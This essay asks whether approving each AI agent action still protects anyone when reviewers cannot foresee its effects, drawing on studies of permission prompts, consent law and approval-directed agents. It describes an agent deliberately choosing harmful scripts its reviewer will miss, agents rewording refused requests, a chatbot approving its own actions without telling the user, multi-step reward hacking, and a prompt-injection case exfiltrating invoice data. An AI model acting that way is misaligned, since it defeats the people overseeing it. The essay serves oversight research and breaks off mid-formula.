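# Does approving each AI action still mean anything when the reviewer cannot judge what the action will do?

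## Approval gates and the ways a reviewer can fail to know what an action will do

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the *actions* the model requests, such as running a command, editing a file, sending a message or starting a laboratory instrument. After each action, the software returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Some actions delete data, spend money or disclose secrets, so developers often put them behind an *approval gate*, which blocks each one until a *reviewer* allows it. The reviewer may be the person who set the task or a second model.

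An approval gate is meant to have a person judge a model's planned action before it runs. This takes *foresight*, the ability to tell in advance which of the action's effects matter. Reviewers often lack it. They have a few seconds to judge a line of code or a sentence describing one. People who build and study agents disagree about what an approval given under these conditions is worth.

### How a gate works

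In an invented case, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to clear out duplicate customer accounts. The agent reads the shop's code, writes a script called cleanup.sql, and asks to run it on the live database.

The request is a piece of structured text that names a tool (here the command line) and the exact command. Before it reaches the database, the program around the model intercepts it and compares it with a list of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, the program looks first for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires asking the user, then for one that permits it, and applies the first match. Because the program enforces these rules, instructions in a prompt can affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar filter as a general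 design pattern, in which the system blocks dangerous actions, passes low-risk ones automatically, and leaves the rest to a human.

No rule covers the shop's script, so the program holds the action and shows the developer a question. In Claude Code, the question contains a short description, the command, and a choice of answers. The developer would see something like "Remove duplicate customer records", then a line that runs cleanup.sql against the shop's database. If she answers yes, the program runs the command and gives the agent the output. If she answers no, the command does not run, and she can attach a reason, which goes to the model. The agent then continues the task and may make a different request.

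She can also answer yes and tell the program not to ask again about commands of this sort. Her approval then covers a whole family of actions, most of which nobody has seen yet. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff who used its coding agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with the word "python", a rule that permits more or less any program.

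Approval gates differ in when review happens and who does it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes approval before a consequential action, review after it, and letting the agent run freely until a warning sign triggers a halt. The Auto-review system that Trębacz and colleagues built replaces the human reviewer with a separate instance of Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this instance receives a condensed transcript of the session and the exact request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 ran without review in a *sandbox*, a confined environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The other 720 needed to cross the sandbox's boundary and went to the model reviewer, which refused seven.

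### Why the reviewer may not know

Suppose the script the developer is being asked to approve will delete the duplicates, but will also wipe the order history of several thousand customers whose accounts merely look alike. There are four reasons she might not know this.

The reviewer may not have the facts she needs. For example, the prompt gives a file's name but not its contents. Often the missing fact comes from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. A vendor's note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals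 the breach. A breach that a reviewer can recognise only by relating an action to earlier steps is called a *cumulative violation*. The facts are still recorded in a log, however, and a better display could show them to the reviewer.

A reviewer may also have the facts but lack the time to work out what the action will do. With the full 600-line script and the rules by which deleting a row in one table deletes rows in others, a patient database administrator could trace the damage in an afternoon, but the developer's agent sits idle until she responds. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool, and another said there was no way to get through all the requests. Of the respondents who answered the questions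 on permissions, 33.6% said they skim requests and 20.6% said they approve by default. The hard cases also tend to be left to the human. Claude Code asks the user when it cannot fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters because they exceed what its analysis can handle.

Even an afternoon might not be enough to work out what the deletion will do. Whether it stalls the shop's checkout depends on how many customers are buying at that moment, which other jobs have locked the same tables, and how a program another team wrote years ago handles a missing record. No one at the company knows all of this, and a test on a copy of the database would lack the live traffic. Michael and Roesner (2026) also point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that agents are nondeterministic and can take an arbitrary range of actions, so even someone who understood the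 script perfectly could not be sure what the agent would do with its output. The line between effects that take too long to work out and effects that no one could work out is blurred, and better tools would move it, but more review time helps mainly with the first kind.

The last possibility is concealment, in which the agent or an outsider chose this script, out of the many that would finish the task, because its bad effects are hidden. An outsider can do this by planting instructions in a document that the agent reads, as in the invoice case.

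Concealment is a different kind of problem from ordinary uncertainty. When a script is harmful by accident, the harm is unrelated to what the reviewer tends to check. Her past record is then a fair guide to her future one, an innocent appearance is some evidence of innocence, and a second review of the same sort will catch some of what the first missed. None of this holds when an agent chooses which script to submit by predicting what she will miss. Suppose she would refuse 90% of harmful scripts of a certain type, so an agent that submits one at random gets through one time in ten. If the agent instead drafts twenty, predicts correctly which of them she would refuse, and submits one of the others, it fails only when she would have refused all twenty. If her verdicts are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. Her catch rate has dropped from 90% to 12%,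 although she reviews exactly as she did before. Real agents do not predict reviewers perfectly, and verdicts on similar scripts are not independent, but choosing scripts this way lowers her catch rate even without those assumptions.

This selection can also happen without deliberate scheming. Trębacz and colleagues note that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. An agent that rewords a refused request until it passes is also selecting, which is partly why their system stops a session after repeated refusals. They also say that Auto-review should not be relied on against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model can submit a request that looks benign or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

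### What "meaningful" can mean

Whether approval is still meaningful despite these failures depends on what it was meant to achieve. "Meaningful" can refer to at least three properties, and a gate can have one of them without the others.

Approval can sort harmful actions from harmless ones, and two rates measure how well. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Reviewers who see very little can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones, though badly. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them malicious. The twenty who saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the next step, approved 55.0% of the malicious requests and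 91.7% of the harmless ones, for a catch rate of 45% and a false refusal rate of 8.3%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) argues that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent finally executes. If the agent can edit cleanup.sql after the developer approves it but before it runs, she has approved only a file name. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact arguments the reviewer saw, and check again if those change. A refusal can also fail to block an action. Anthropic warns that a rule against "git push", the command that publishes code changes, does not match the same operation written slightly differently, and is not a security boundary. When Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in mid-2026, they found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own action without telling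 the user, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". In one case, it created an email draft this way.

Finally, approval can make someone answerable. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions. A reviewer can be answerable for an action without knowing, when she approves it, what it will do. A developer who approves every action filters out none of them, but her approval still releases each one and the log still records her name. That record does not settle whether it is fair to hold her responsible.

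### What a gate is worth

For the sorting sense one can put a value on a gate. Compare a gate with no gate at all. Per action, the expected gain is

V = p·h·L − (1−p)·f·C − R

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, h the catch rate, f the false refusal rate, L the loss from a harmful action that runs, C the loss from refusing a harmless one, and R the burden of the review itself. The first term is the harm the gate averts, and the second is the good work it obstructs. The formula assumes that the reviewer's decision is binding, since it counts all of L as averted whenever the reviewer refuses a harmful action, and it leaves out answerability.

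Suppose h equals f. The reviewer then refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often, and her verdict carries no information about the action. She might as well roll dice. Write q for the common rate and the formula becomes

V = q·[p·L − (1−p)·C] − R

The bracketed term is the gain from refusing every action, excluding the cost of review. If it is negative, refusing actions at random loses money on average. If it is positive, refusing at random gains money on average, but refusing every action gains more and needs no reviewer. An uninformed reviewer is therefore never the best choice.

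In a hypothetical case, an agent requests 10,000 actions, 10 of which would each cause $50,000 in harm. Refusing a harmless action costs $100, and review is free.

| Reviewer | h | f | Harm averted | Cost of wrongful refusals | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts poorly | 14% | 3% | $70,000 | $29,970 | +$40,030 |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | $15,000 | $29,970 | −$14,970 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | $500,000 | $999,000 | −$499,000 |

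The reviewer in the top row misses 86% of the harmful actions but still produces a net gain of about $40,000. The reviewer in the next row refuses almost as many requests and produces a net loss of about $15,000. If review is free, a gate breaks even when h/f, the rate of refusing harmful actions divided by the rate of refusing harmless ones, equals (1−p)·C/(p·L), which is almost exactly 2 on these figures. A reviewer with weak foresight can therefore be worth having if she is at least twice as likely to refuse a harmful action as a harmless one. Concealment can lower this ratio. If an agent picks harmful actions that look less suspicious than its honest ones, h can fall below f, and the reviewer does worse than refusing requests at random.

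Giving reviewers more information does not always improve the ratio of their catch rate to their false refusal rate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, twenty other volunteers saw the exact arguments, the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. They caught 67.5% of malicious requests and wrongly refused 12.5% of legitimate ones. Both rates are one and a half times those for the conventional prompt, so the ratio stayed at 5.4. In the invented example, the fuller display raises the gain from about $142,000 to about $213,000. But if only 3 in 10,000 actions are harmful instead of 10, both gates lose money, about $16,000 with the conventional prompt and $24,000 with the fuller display. The volunteers' rates are unlikely to carry over unchanged, since half of their requests were malicious and a reviewer who meets one in a thousand has less reason to look hard. The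 fuller display also took longer to review. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 38.6 with the log, which over 10,000 requests comes to about 45 hours and 107 hours.

A working gate's own records are not enough to calculate h, the catch rate. The seven refusals among 720 requests at OpenAI suggest that f is around 1% or lower, if nearly all of the requests were harmless, but nobody knows how many of the 713 approved actions did unnoticed damage. To measure the catch rate, Trębacz and colleagues had to construct cases. Their model reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent moved data, weakened security or did something irreversible. That is far higher than the volunteers' catch rate, but the requests were synthetic and different from those the volunteers reviewed. The result also does not extend to an agent that chooses its requests with the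 reviewer in mind.

People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about which term to work on. One view is that approval without foresight gives only false assurance, because it barely separates h from f while leading the people who rely on it to grant agents more freedom than they otherwise would. A second view is that an agent should take only actions its reviewer understands, and that the resulting refusals are worth accepting. A third is that reviewers can get enough help to judge through *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that let a weaker or slower overseer assess the work of a more capable system, usually with other models assisting. A fourth is that limits on actions can replace foresight if agents are confined to *bounded actions*. The surrounding system caps the worst possible effect of these actions regardless of what the agent intends, so L stays small even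 when the reviewer is wrong.

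## The view that approval without foresight gives only false assurance

Some critics hold that a gate with an uninformed reviewer can be worse than no gate at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An approval protects people only if the reviewer's answer depends on what the action will do.
2. A reviewer without foresight cannot make her answer depend on that.
3. Other people nevertheless treat an approved action as a checked one.
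4. So a gate can add confidence without adding safety, and people who feel safe give agents more freedom.

The argument holds fully only for a reviewer who knows nothing. Most reviewers know a little, so it matters whether people's confidence in the gate exceeds the protection it gives. Suppose a firm's gate stops 45% of harmful actions, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with a conventional prompt. If the firm's managers feel reassured enough to let agents take twice as many risky actions, the 55% of harmful actions that get through will cause 110% of the harm the firm would have suffered with the old volume and no gate. The break-even point is 1/(1 − h) times the old volume, where h is the catch rate. That is about 1.8 times at 45% and ten times at 90%. This calculation holds only if the extra actions are as dangerous as the old ones, and it leaves out the benefit of the extra work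 the firm gets done.

### Reviewers who get worse with practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They expect users to end up certifying "actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate".

On their account, the user of an agent is trying to get something done while also being supposed to judge each step as an expert would and keep track of the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. Most requests are routine, so she starts to judge them quickly and by habit. She trusts the agent's stated plan to match what it will do, or assumes that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent is doing the work that used to keep her in practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine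 can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. A developer who has let an agent write her database scripts for a year may understand cleanup.sql less well than she would have at the start.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains its model on them, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The model would then unintentionally be trained to produce requests that get past reviewers.

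The evidence for this is uneven. Researchers have documented lost skill and attention among operators of automated systems for decades. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely on developers' accounts of their own boredom, a study of experienced programmers, and findings about other uses of language models. One of these findings, which they describe as initial evidence, is reduced brain connectivity in an essay-writing study. They do not report a study that follows people approving agents' actions for months and measures whether they catch fewer harmful ones. They respond to the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference makes the user's job harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn to do it.

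People who hold this view want to keep the reviewer but change how she works. They propose that she record her own judgment before she sees the agent's recommendation, regularly do the task without AI, and review only actions whose approval does not benefit her. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether she notices them. This last idea addresses false assurance most directly, because managers can base their confidence on the measured share of planted errors she catches.

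### Where the confidence comes from

On this view, the people who treat approved actions as checked are mainly managers, courts and legislators. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give "a false sense of security".

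One of Green's main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. If the score may change sentences, judges have to catch its errors, but studies from several US jurisdictions show them overriding such tools to detain people the tool would have released, often in racially biased ways.

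In *Loomis*, the court allowed the tool on the condition that the judge exercised oversight. Some laws work the same way. The EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". In such cases, human review is meant to replace a stricter safeguard.

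This is good evidence that adding human review helps get a system permitted, but weaker evidence that an approval step makes people careless about their other protections. Green argues the second point from cases and does not measure it. Measuring it for agents would require comparing similar teams with and without approval prompts, to see whether those with prompts kept fewer backups or gave their agents broader access. Neither Green nor Mitchell and colleagues make this comparison. The OpenAI staff who let Codex run every command beginning with "python" did loosen a safeguard, but they may well have done so because the prompts were a nuisance, not because they trusted the prompts.

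Green's cases also differ from an agent's approval gate because a judge or police officer usually has information about the case that the algorithm lacks, and can use it. Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. A developer reviewing a shell command may know only what the agent shows her, which gives her less chance of catching errors.

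### What consent requires in law and medicine

The argument's first premise is that the value of an approval depends on what the action will do. Law and medicine have long had to decide how much a person must know before her consent counts, and they use more than one standard.

Under US agency law, a person (the principal) can accept afterwards something her agent did on her behalf without authority, which lawyers call ratification. An AI agent is not a person in this sense, so the comparison is only an analogy. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal's acceptance counts only if she knows all the material facts and makes clear which conduct she is accepting. DeMott was the Reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of this law. In one case she discusses, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the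 money. The client recovered the sum from a state fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping it. The court would not hold that he had without further investigation of the facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". That standard supports the critics, because a developer who approves cleanup.sql from its file name would not have validly approved what it does.

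An approval gate, however, comes before the action, and the law is far less strict about authority that a principal gives in advance. DeMott notes that a principal can consent in general terms to everything the agent does on her behalf, without approving each deal. A shop owner, for example, can send a buyer to a trade fair without knowing what he will buy. This supports the defenders of gates, who can argue that a person may authorise an act without foreseeing it.

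But the law can be lenient here partly because a human agent has duties of his own. Under the rules collected in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), he must act loyally for the principal's benefit and stay within his authority. An AI agent owes no such legal duties, and developers install gates because they doubt it will always do what the user would want. The rules are stricter when a human agent's loyalty is in question, for example if he wants to sell the principal his own goods. He must then disclose every material fact he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, and her consent must cover a specific act or a specified type of act.

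A principal can validly consent without knowing certain facts if she has shown that she does not wish to know them, provided the agent acts in good faith and deals fairly with her. The critics' complaint applies most strongly to a different kind of approval, in which the reviewer wrongly believes she has learned what matters from the prompt.

Informed consent in medicine falls between these standards. A patient has to understand the material risks of an operation and the alternatives to it, but she does not have to predict the outcome. For the online shop, this would mean telling the developer that the script can delete order records and that no backup exists, but she would not need to know which customers will lose their history. The analogy supports the view that reviewers can get enough help to judge, since a better prompt could state the risks. It also counts against the first premise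 if "what the action will do" means its exact outcome.

The medical analogy is limited, though, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas the shop's customers could lose their order history without having been asked. The developer cannot consent on their behalf merely by understanding the risk. When an action could harm other people, the approval step should be judged by whether it prevents that harm.

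### What approval does without foresight

Defenders of gates reply that approval has other functions, such as confirming that the principal wanted the action. Surapani and colleagues argue that, besides the agent holding a valid credential, the right person must have authorised the particular action as part of the task. Suppose planted instructions lead the online shop's agent to ask to email the customer list to an outside address. The developer can refuse the request without foreseeing its consequences, because she asked the agent to remove duplicate accounts, which doesn't involve sending email.

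In this case her answer separates harmful actions from harmless ones, because actions unrelated to the task are more likely to be harmful. The second premise is too strong, because a reviewer can sort actions by whether she wanted them even if she cannot work out their effects. But this method fails for cleanup.sql, which she did want, and for a cumulative violation in which every step looks like part of the job.

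Approval also slows the agent down. At the volunteers' median of 16.3 seconds per decision, an agent that would otherwise run one command a second runs about 37 commands in ten minutes instead of 600, so there is far less damage to undo if an alarm goes off. However, a timer would give the same delay without taking up anyone's attention, and a delay between commands doesn't help if the first one erases the table.

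Software can log an agent's actions whether or not anyone approves them, but an approval step also records what the reviewer saw and how she answered. This record can clear her as well as incriminate her. If it shows that the prompt gave only a file name, an investigator can trace the failure to the prompt's design. Anyone who later contests the action can also cite the record.

Finally, an approval gate settles in advance who is responsible for the action. A developer who knows her name is on the approval has a reason to read the script or insist on a backup first. Without a named person, the user, her employer and the company that built the model can each blame the others. This is the strongest part of the reply, because a timer or an automatic log cannot make anyone responsible. But it depends on whether the reviewer can fairly be held responsible.

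### Whether it is fair to make the reviewer answer

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people who had little control over an automated system end up taking the blame for its failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant thought there was too much water in the system and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and the gauge they relied on misled them. Newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish also discusses a 2015 Tesla proposal that closely resembles an approval gate. A driver would "sign off" on each of a self-driving car's lane changes by clicking the turn signal. The click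 would make the lane change the driver's decision, however little control she had over how the car carried it out.

Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer, not the technicians, took the blame. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Her cases establish that blame can fall on the nearest person, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often it does.

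A reviewer's lack of knowledge does not by itself make it unfair to hold them responsible. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employer knew about them. But that liability falls on the party with the right to control how the work is done, whereas a moral crumple zone puts the blame on someone without that control. Lack of control is therefore a better objection to blaming the reviewer than lack of foresight. The shop's developer can fairly answer for running a script on live data without a backup, because she could have chosen differently without understanding the script. If her employer gave the agent permission to delete live records, and the toolmaker designed a prompt that hid the script's contents, they should answer for those choices.

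Green reports that after Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology's vendors blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that even reliable human oversight would shift responsibility away from the officials who choose such systems. He would require agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then to win public approval. For the approval of AI actions, the equivalent evidence would be the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, measured before anyone relies on their approval.

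### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already links human oversight to what the overseer can understand. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

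This list does not require a person to approve each action or predict its outcome. But a prompt would still seem to fall short of the standard if the overseer cannot interpret what she is approving. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that agents can meet the standard in practice, because it depends on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and to halt or undo its actions.

Many agents will never have to meet this requirement. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for eight listed areas such as education and the administration of justice. A coding agent at an online shop would probably fall outside it. The duties are also not yet in force, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some types of system and 2 August 2028 for others.

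Even then, the Act will require less of organisations that use these systems than of companies that provide them. Users must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, follow the provider's instructions, and suspend the system if serious risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act does not oblige users to implement the provider's oversight measures. On this reading, a provider could build an informative approval gate and a user could lawfully run the system without it.

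## The view that an agent should take only actions its reviewer understands

On one view, a reviewer should refuse any action whose effects she cannot work out, and the agent must then find a clearer way to do the job or leave it undone. The online shop's developer would refuse cleanup.sql, even though she had found nothing wrong with it, because she could not tell which records it would delete. Under this rule, an agent could not get a harmful script approved by making it obscure, but it could still do so by making the script look simple.

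### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more ambitious version of this idea in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur chooses actions only by predicting what Hugh would approve, whereas an agent at an ordinary approval gate can choose them by any method and the reviewer can only block them.

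Hugh, the reviewer, rates an action by the consequences he can anticipate. If Arthur, the agent, plays chess this way, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Whichever of them is less able therefore limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Christiano thought this limit would be bearable because the rating is mostly hypothetical. Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate a decision after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers, even if the real Hugh would never have time to consider it. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next rather than which move to make. Billions of small judgements that he understands might add up to far better chess than his own.

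Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage under this approach. An agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. But if Hugh rated actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur would merely work half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved actions that concealed the problem.

Arthur's choices depend on how Hugh assigns his ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if he drives across it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh's ratings instead reflect the stakes, and he deducts 1 point for a needless detour and 1,000 for a collapse, crossing has an expected penalty of 10 points and the detour has one of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.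 Christiano also suggests that Hugh give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. The shop's developer could apply the same standard by refusing a deletion when the agent has not checked for a backup, even if she knows that one exists.

An overseer will overrate some actions because he misunderstands them, and an agent that maximises his ratings might find those actions and take them. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to the agent's thinking, so that it also chooses what to think about by predicting the overseer's approval. The overseer would presumably not approve of a search for actions he would overrate. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent whose thinking worked entirely this way.

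A 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, argues that no human could inspect every plan of an advanced AI, even if the AI expressed its plans in terms he understood. A person going about his day already considers several plans a second, or millions a year. A learned imitation of the reviewer would therefore have to do the rating, and it might diverge from the real reviewer. The reviewer's ignorance would also limit the agent's thinking. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider an experiment on a physical effect the reviewer had never heard of, and the imitation would have no basis for rating it.

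The essay still defends part of Christiano's idea. A plan to deceive Hugh might win his praise once it had worked, but Hugh has to find it acceptable now, before he has been fooled. The essay compares this to a man who takes pride in his honesty because someone he admires values it. He dislikes the thought of tricking that person into praising him, even if he is sure the trick would work. The essay leaves open whether this comparison leads to a safe design.

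### Where understanding stops

Suppose the shop's agent has found over thousands of runs that an odd combination of database settings keeps the checkout fast during large deletions. Neither the developer nor the agent can explain why. Under the rule, the developer has to refuse the settings even if they are harmless.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described a larger version of this problem. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand it. Refusing, he said, means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". He also thinks competition makes that limit hard to accept, because developers who slow down lose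 ground to those who don't.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the loss is temporary. Reviewers will get better tools and may eventually work out why the database settings help. But by then the agent will probably have improved too, and will be proposing other actions they cannot follow. The loss ends only if reviewers' understanding catches up with the agent's and keeps pace with it.

Another reply is that a good record should count as understanding. On this view, the developer does not need to know why the settings work if she can see that they have worked a thousand times. People accept many medicines on this basis. But a record covers only the effects somebody measured. If the settings keep the checkout fast by skipping a check that payments match orders, the record of checkout speeds will still look excellent. A reviewer who relies on that record may approve an action with a bad effect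 she has not seen, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

It is also unclear what counts as understanding an action. If the reviewer must foresee every effect, she has to refuse every request, because every action has some effects that nobody foresees. Deleting a single file, for example, changes how the disk stores the next one and may break a program that someone forgot about years ago. Requiring her to foresee only some effects would let her approve almost anything, since most obscure actions have some effects that are easy to predict.

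A workable rule would require the reviewer to understand only the effects that matter. A *legible action* is one whose relevant effects she can work out from what she sees, in the time she has. For the shop, those effects might be lost records, spent money, disclosed customer data and an interrupted checkout. The developer could approve a script if she can tell whether it could cause any of these, without knowing how the disk will store the next file. This is close to the standard for informed consent in medicine. It largely answers the objection for familiar work, where people have learned from experience what can go wrong. It is a weaker answer for the particle accelerator, because a new kind of machine may fail in a way nobody has anticipated.

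A reviewer might instead ask whether she would approve of the action if it had been her own idea, since her own decisions also have effects she does not foresee. But when she writes a deletion script herself, she usually knows why each line is there, and any harm it does is an accident. An agent may have picked its script out of many because she would miss the flaws, so finding no flaws in a script is weaker evidence that it is safe when the script comes from the agent. She could ask the stricter question of whether she could have reached the same decision by her own reasoning, but an agent that always passed this test would add little beyond speed.

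The reviewer's decisions are not entirely different from the agent's, because people also rely on methods they cannot explain. Even with no AI involved, a network administrator who tries one defence after another until the intrusion alarm goes quiet may have found a setting that disables the alarm, and wrongly believe she has stopped the intrusion. A reviewer who forbids agents to learn by trial and error would avoid this danger, but would also deny them a method that people depend on.

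Refusals can have unforeseen effects too. If a payment service is failing and the agent asks to restart it with a command the developer cannot understand, her refusal keeps customers from paying. The rule makes most sense where doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when the problem is a batch of duplicate accounts.

### What a legibility requirement demands

To satisfy such a rule, an agent would often have to split its work into smaller requests. Instead of submitting a 600-line script, it could ask to list the accounts it regards as duplicates, then to copy their order history to a separate table, then to delete ten of the accounts, and finally to delete the rest. Each request is easier to judge, partly because the output of earlier ones provides relevant facts. But the reviewer has many more requests to read. At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers who had the full log, reviewing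 thirty small requests would take about 19 minutes, and the added volume would be a problem for reviewers who already skim. Reviewers could also more easily miss a violation that builds up over several small steps.

The agent could also write plainer code. It could write out each table's name instead of assembling it while the script runs, put the rule for what counts as a duplicate in one place, and avoid running code it has just downloaded. Software can enforce some of this. Claude Code asks the user about a command it cannot fully parse, but a stricter check could send the command back to the agent to rewrite. This would move work from the reviewer to the agent, though the code would be longer and sometimes slower.

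A further demand is that the agent state the effects it expects specifically enough to be checked. "Remove duplicate customer records" is too vague. "Delete between 1,100 and 1,300 rows from the customers table and none from the orders table" is specific enough for the developer to judge and for a program to compare with the result. Many databases can carry out a deletion provisionally, count the affected rows and undo everything if the count is wrong. This catches errors that the developer would never find by reading the script. It misses any effect that the agent leaves out of its statement and the program does not measure, and it cannot reverse actions such as sending an email.

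Explanations also help if the reviewer can check them. If the agent says two accounts are duplicates because they share an email address and a phone number, the developer can look them up, but she has to take its word if it says only that they are clearly the same customer. Even a true explanation may not be enough, because an agent tends to give reasons for its proposal and she may need the reasons against it. Some of what a model knows also comes from patterns across huge amounts of training data, which it may be unable to put into an argument that anyone could check.

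The rule's cost depends on how many harmless actions the reviewer still cannot understand. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful, she refuses every action she cannot understand and judges the rest perfectly. She prevents all $500,000 of harm but loses $100 for each harmless action she refuses. Excluding the cost of review, the rule breaks even if she cannot understand about half of the harmless actions. It does better than the conventional prompt, which gained about $142,000, only if that share is below about 36%. If only three requests in 10,000 are harmful, the rule breaks even at 15%.

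These thresholds make the rule look better than it is in one respect, because a reviewer can be wrong about an action she thinks she understands, and worse in another, because the agent could often rewrite a refused action for much less than $100. The share of actions that a reviewer cannot understand will also vary greatly between jobs. Most edits to a web page are easy to follow, while few people could predict the effects of tuning a database under live traffic.

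### Training an agent to use plans its overseer can follow

Requiring the reviewer to understand each action before approving it does not change what the agent tends to propose. If developers train the agent only on whether it finishes whole tasks, it may keep finding strategies that its reviewer cannot follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed changing the training instead. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

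Farquhar and colleagues start from *reward hacking*, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call it multi-step when the reward requires at least two steps and none is sufficient alone. An overseer may then see nothing wrong with any single step.

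In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in a situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

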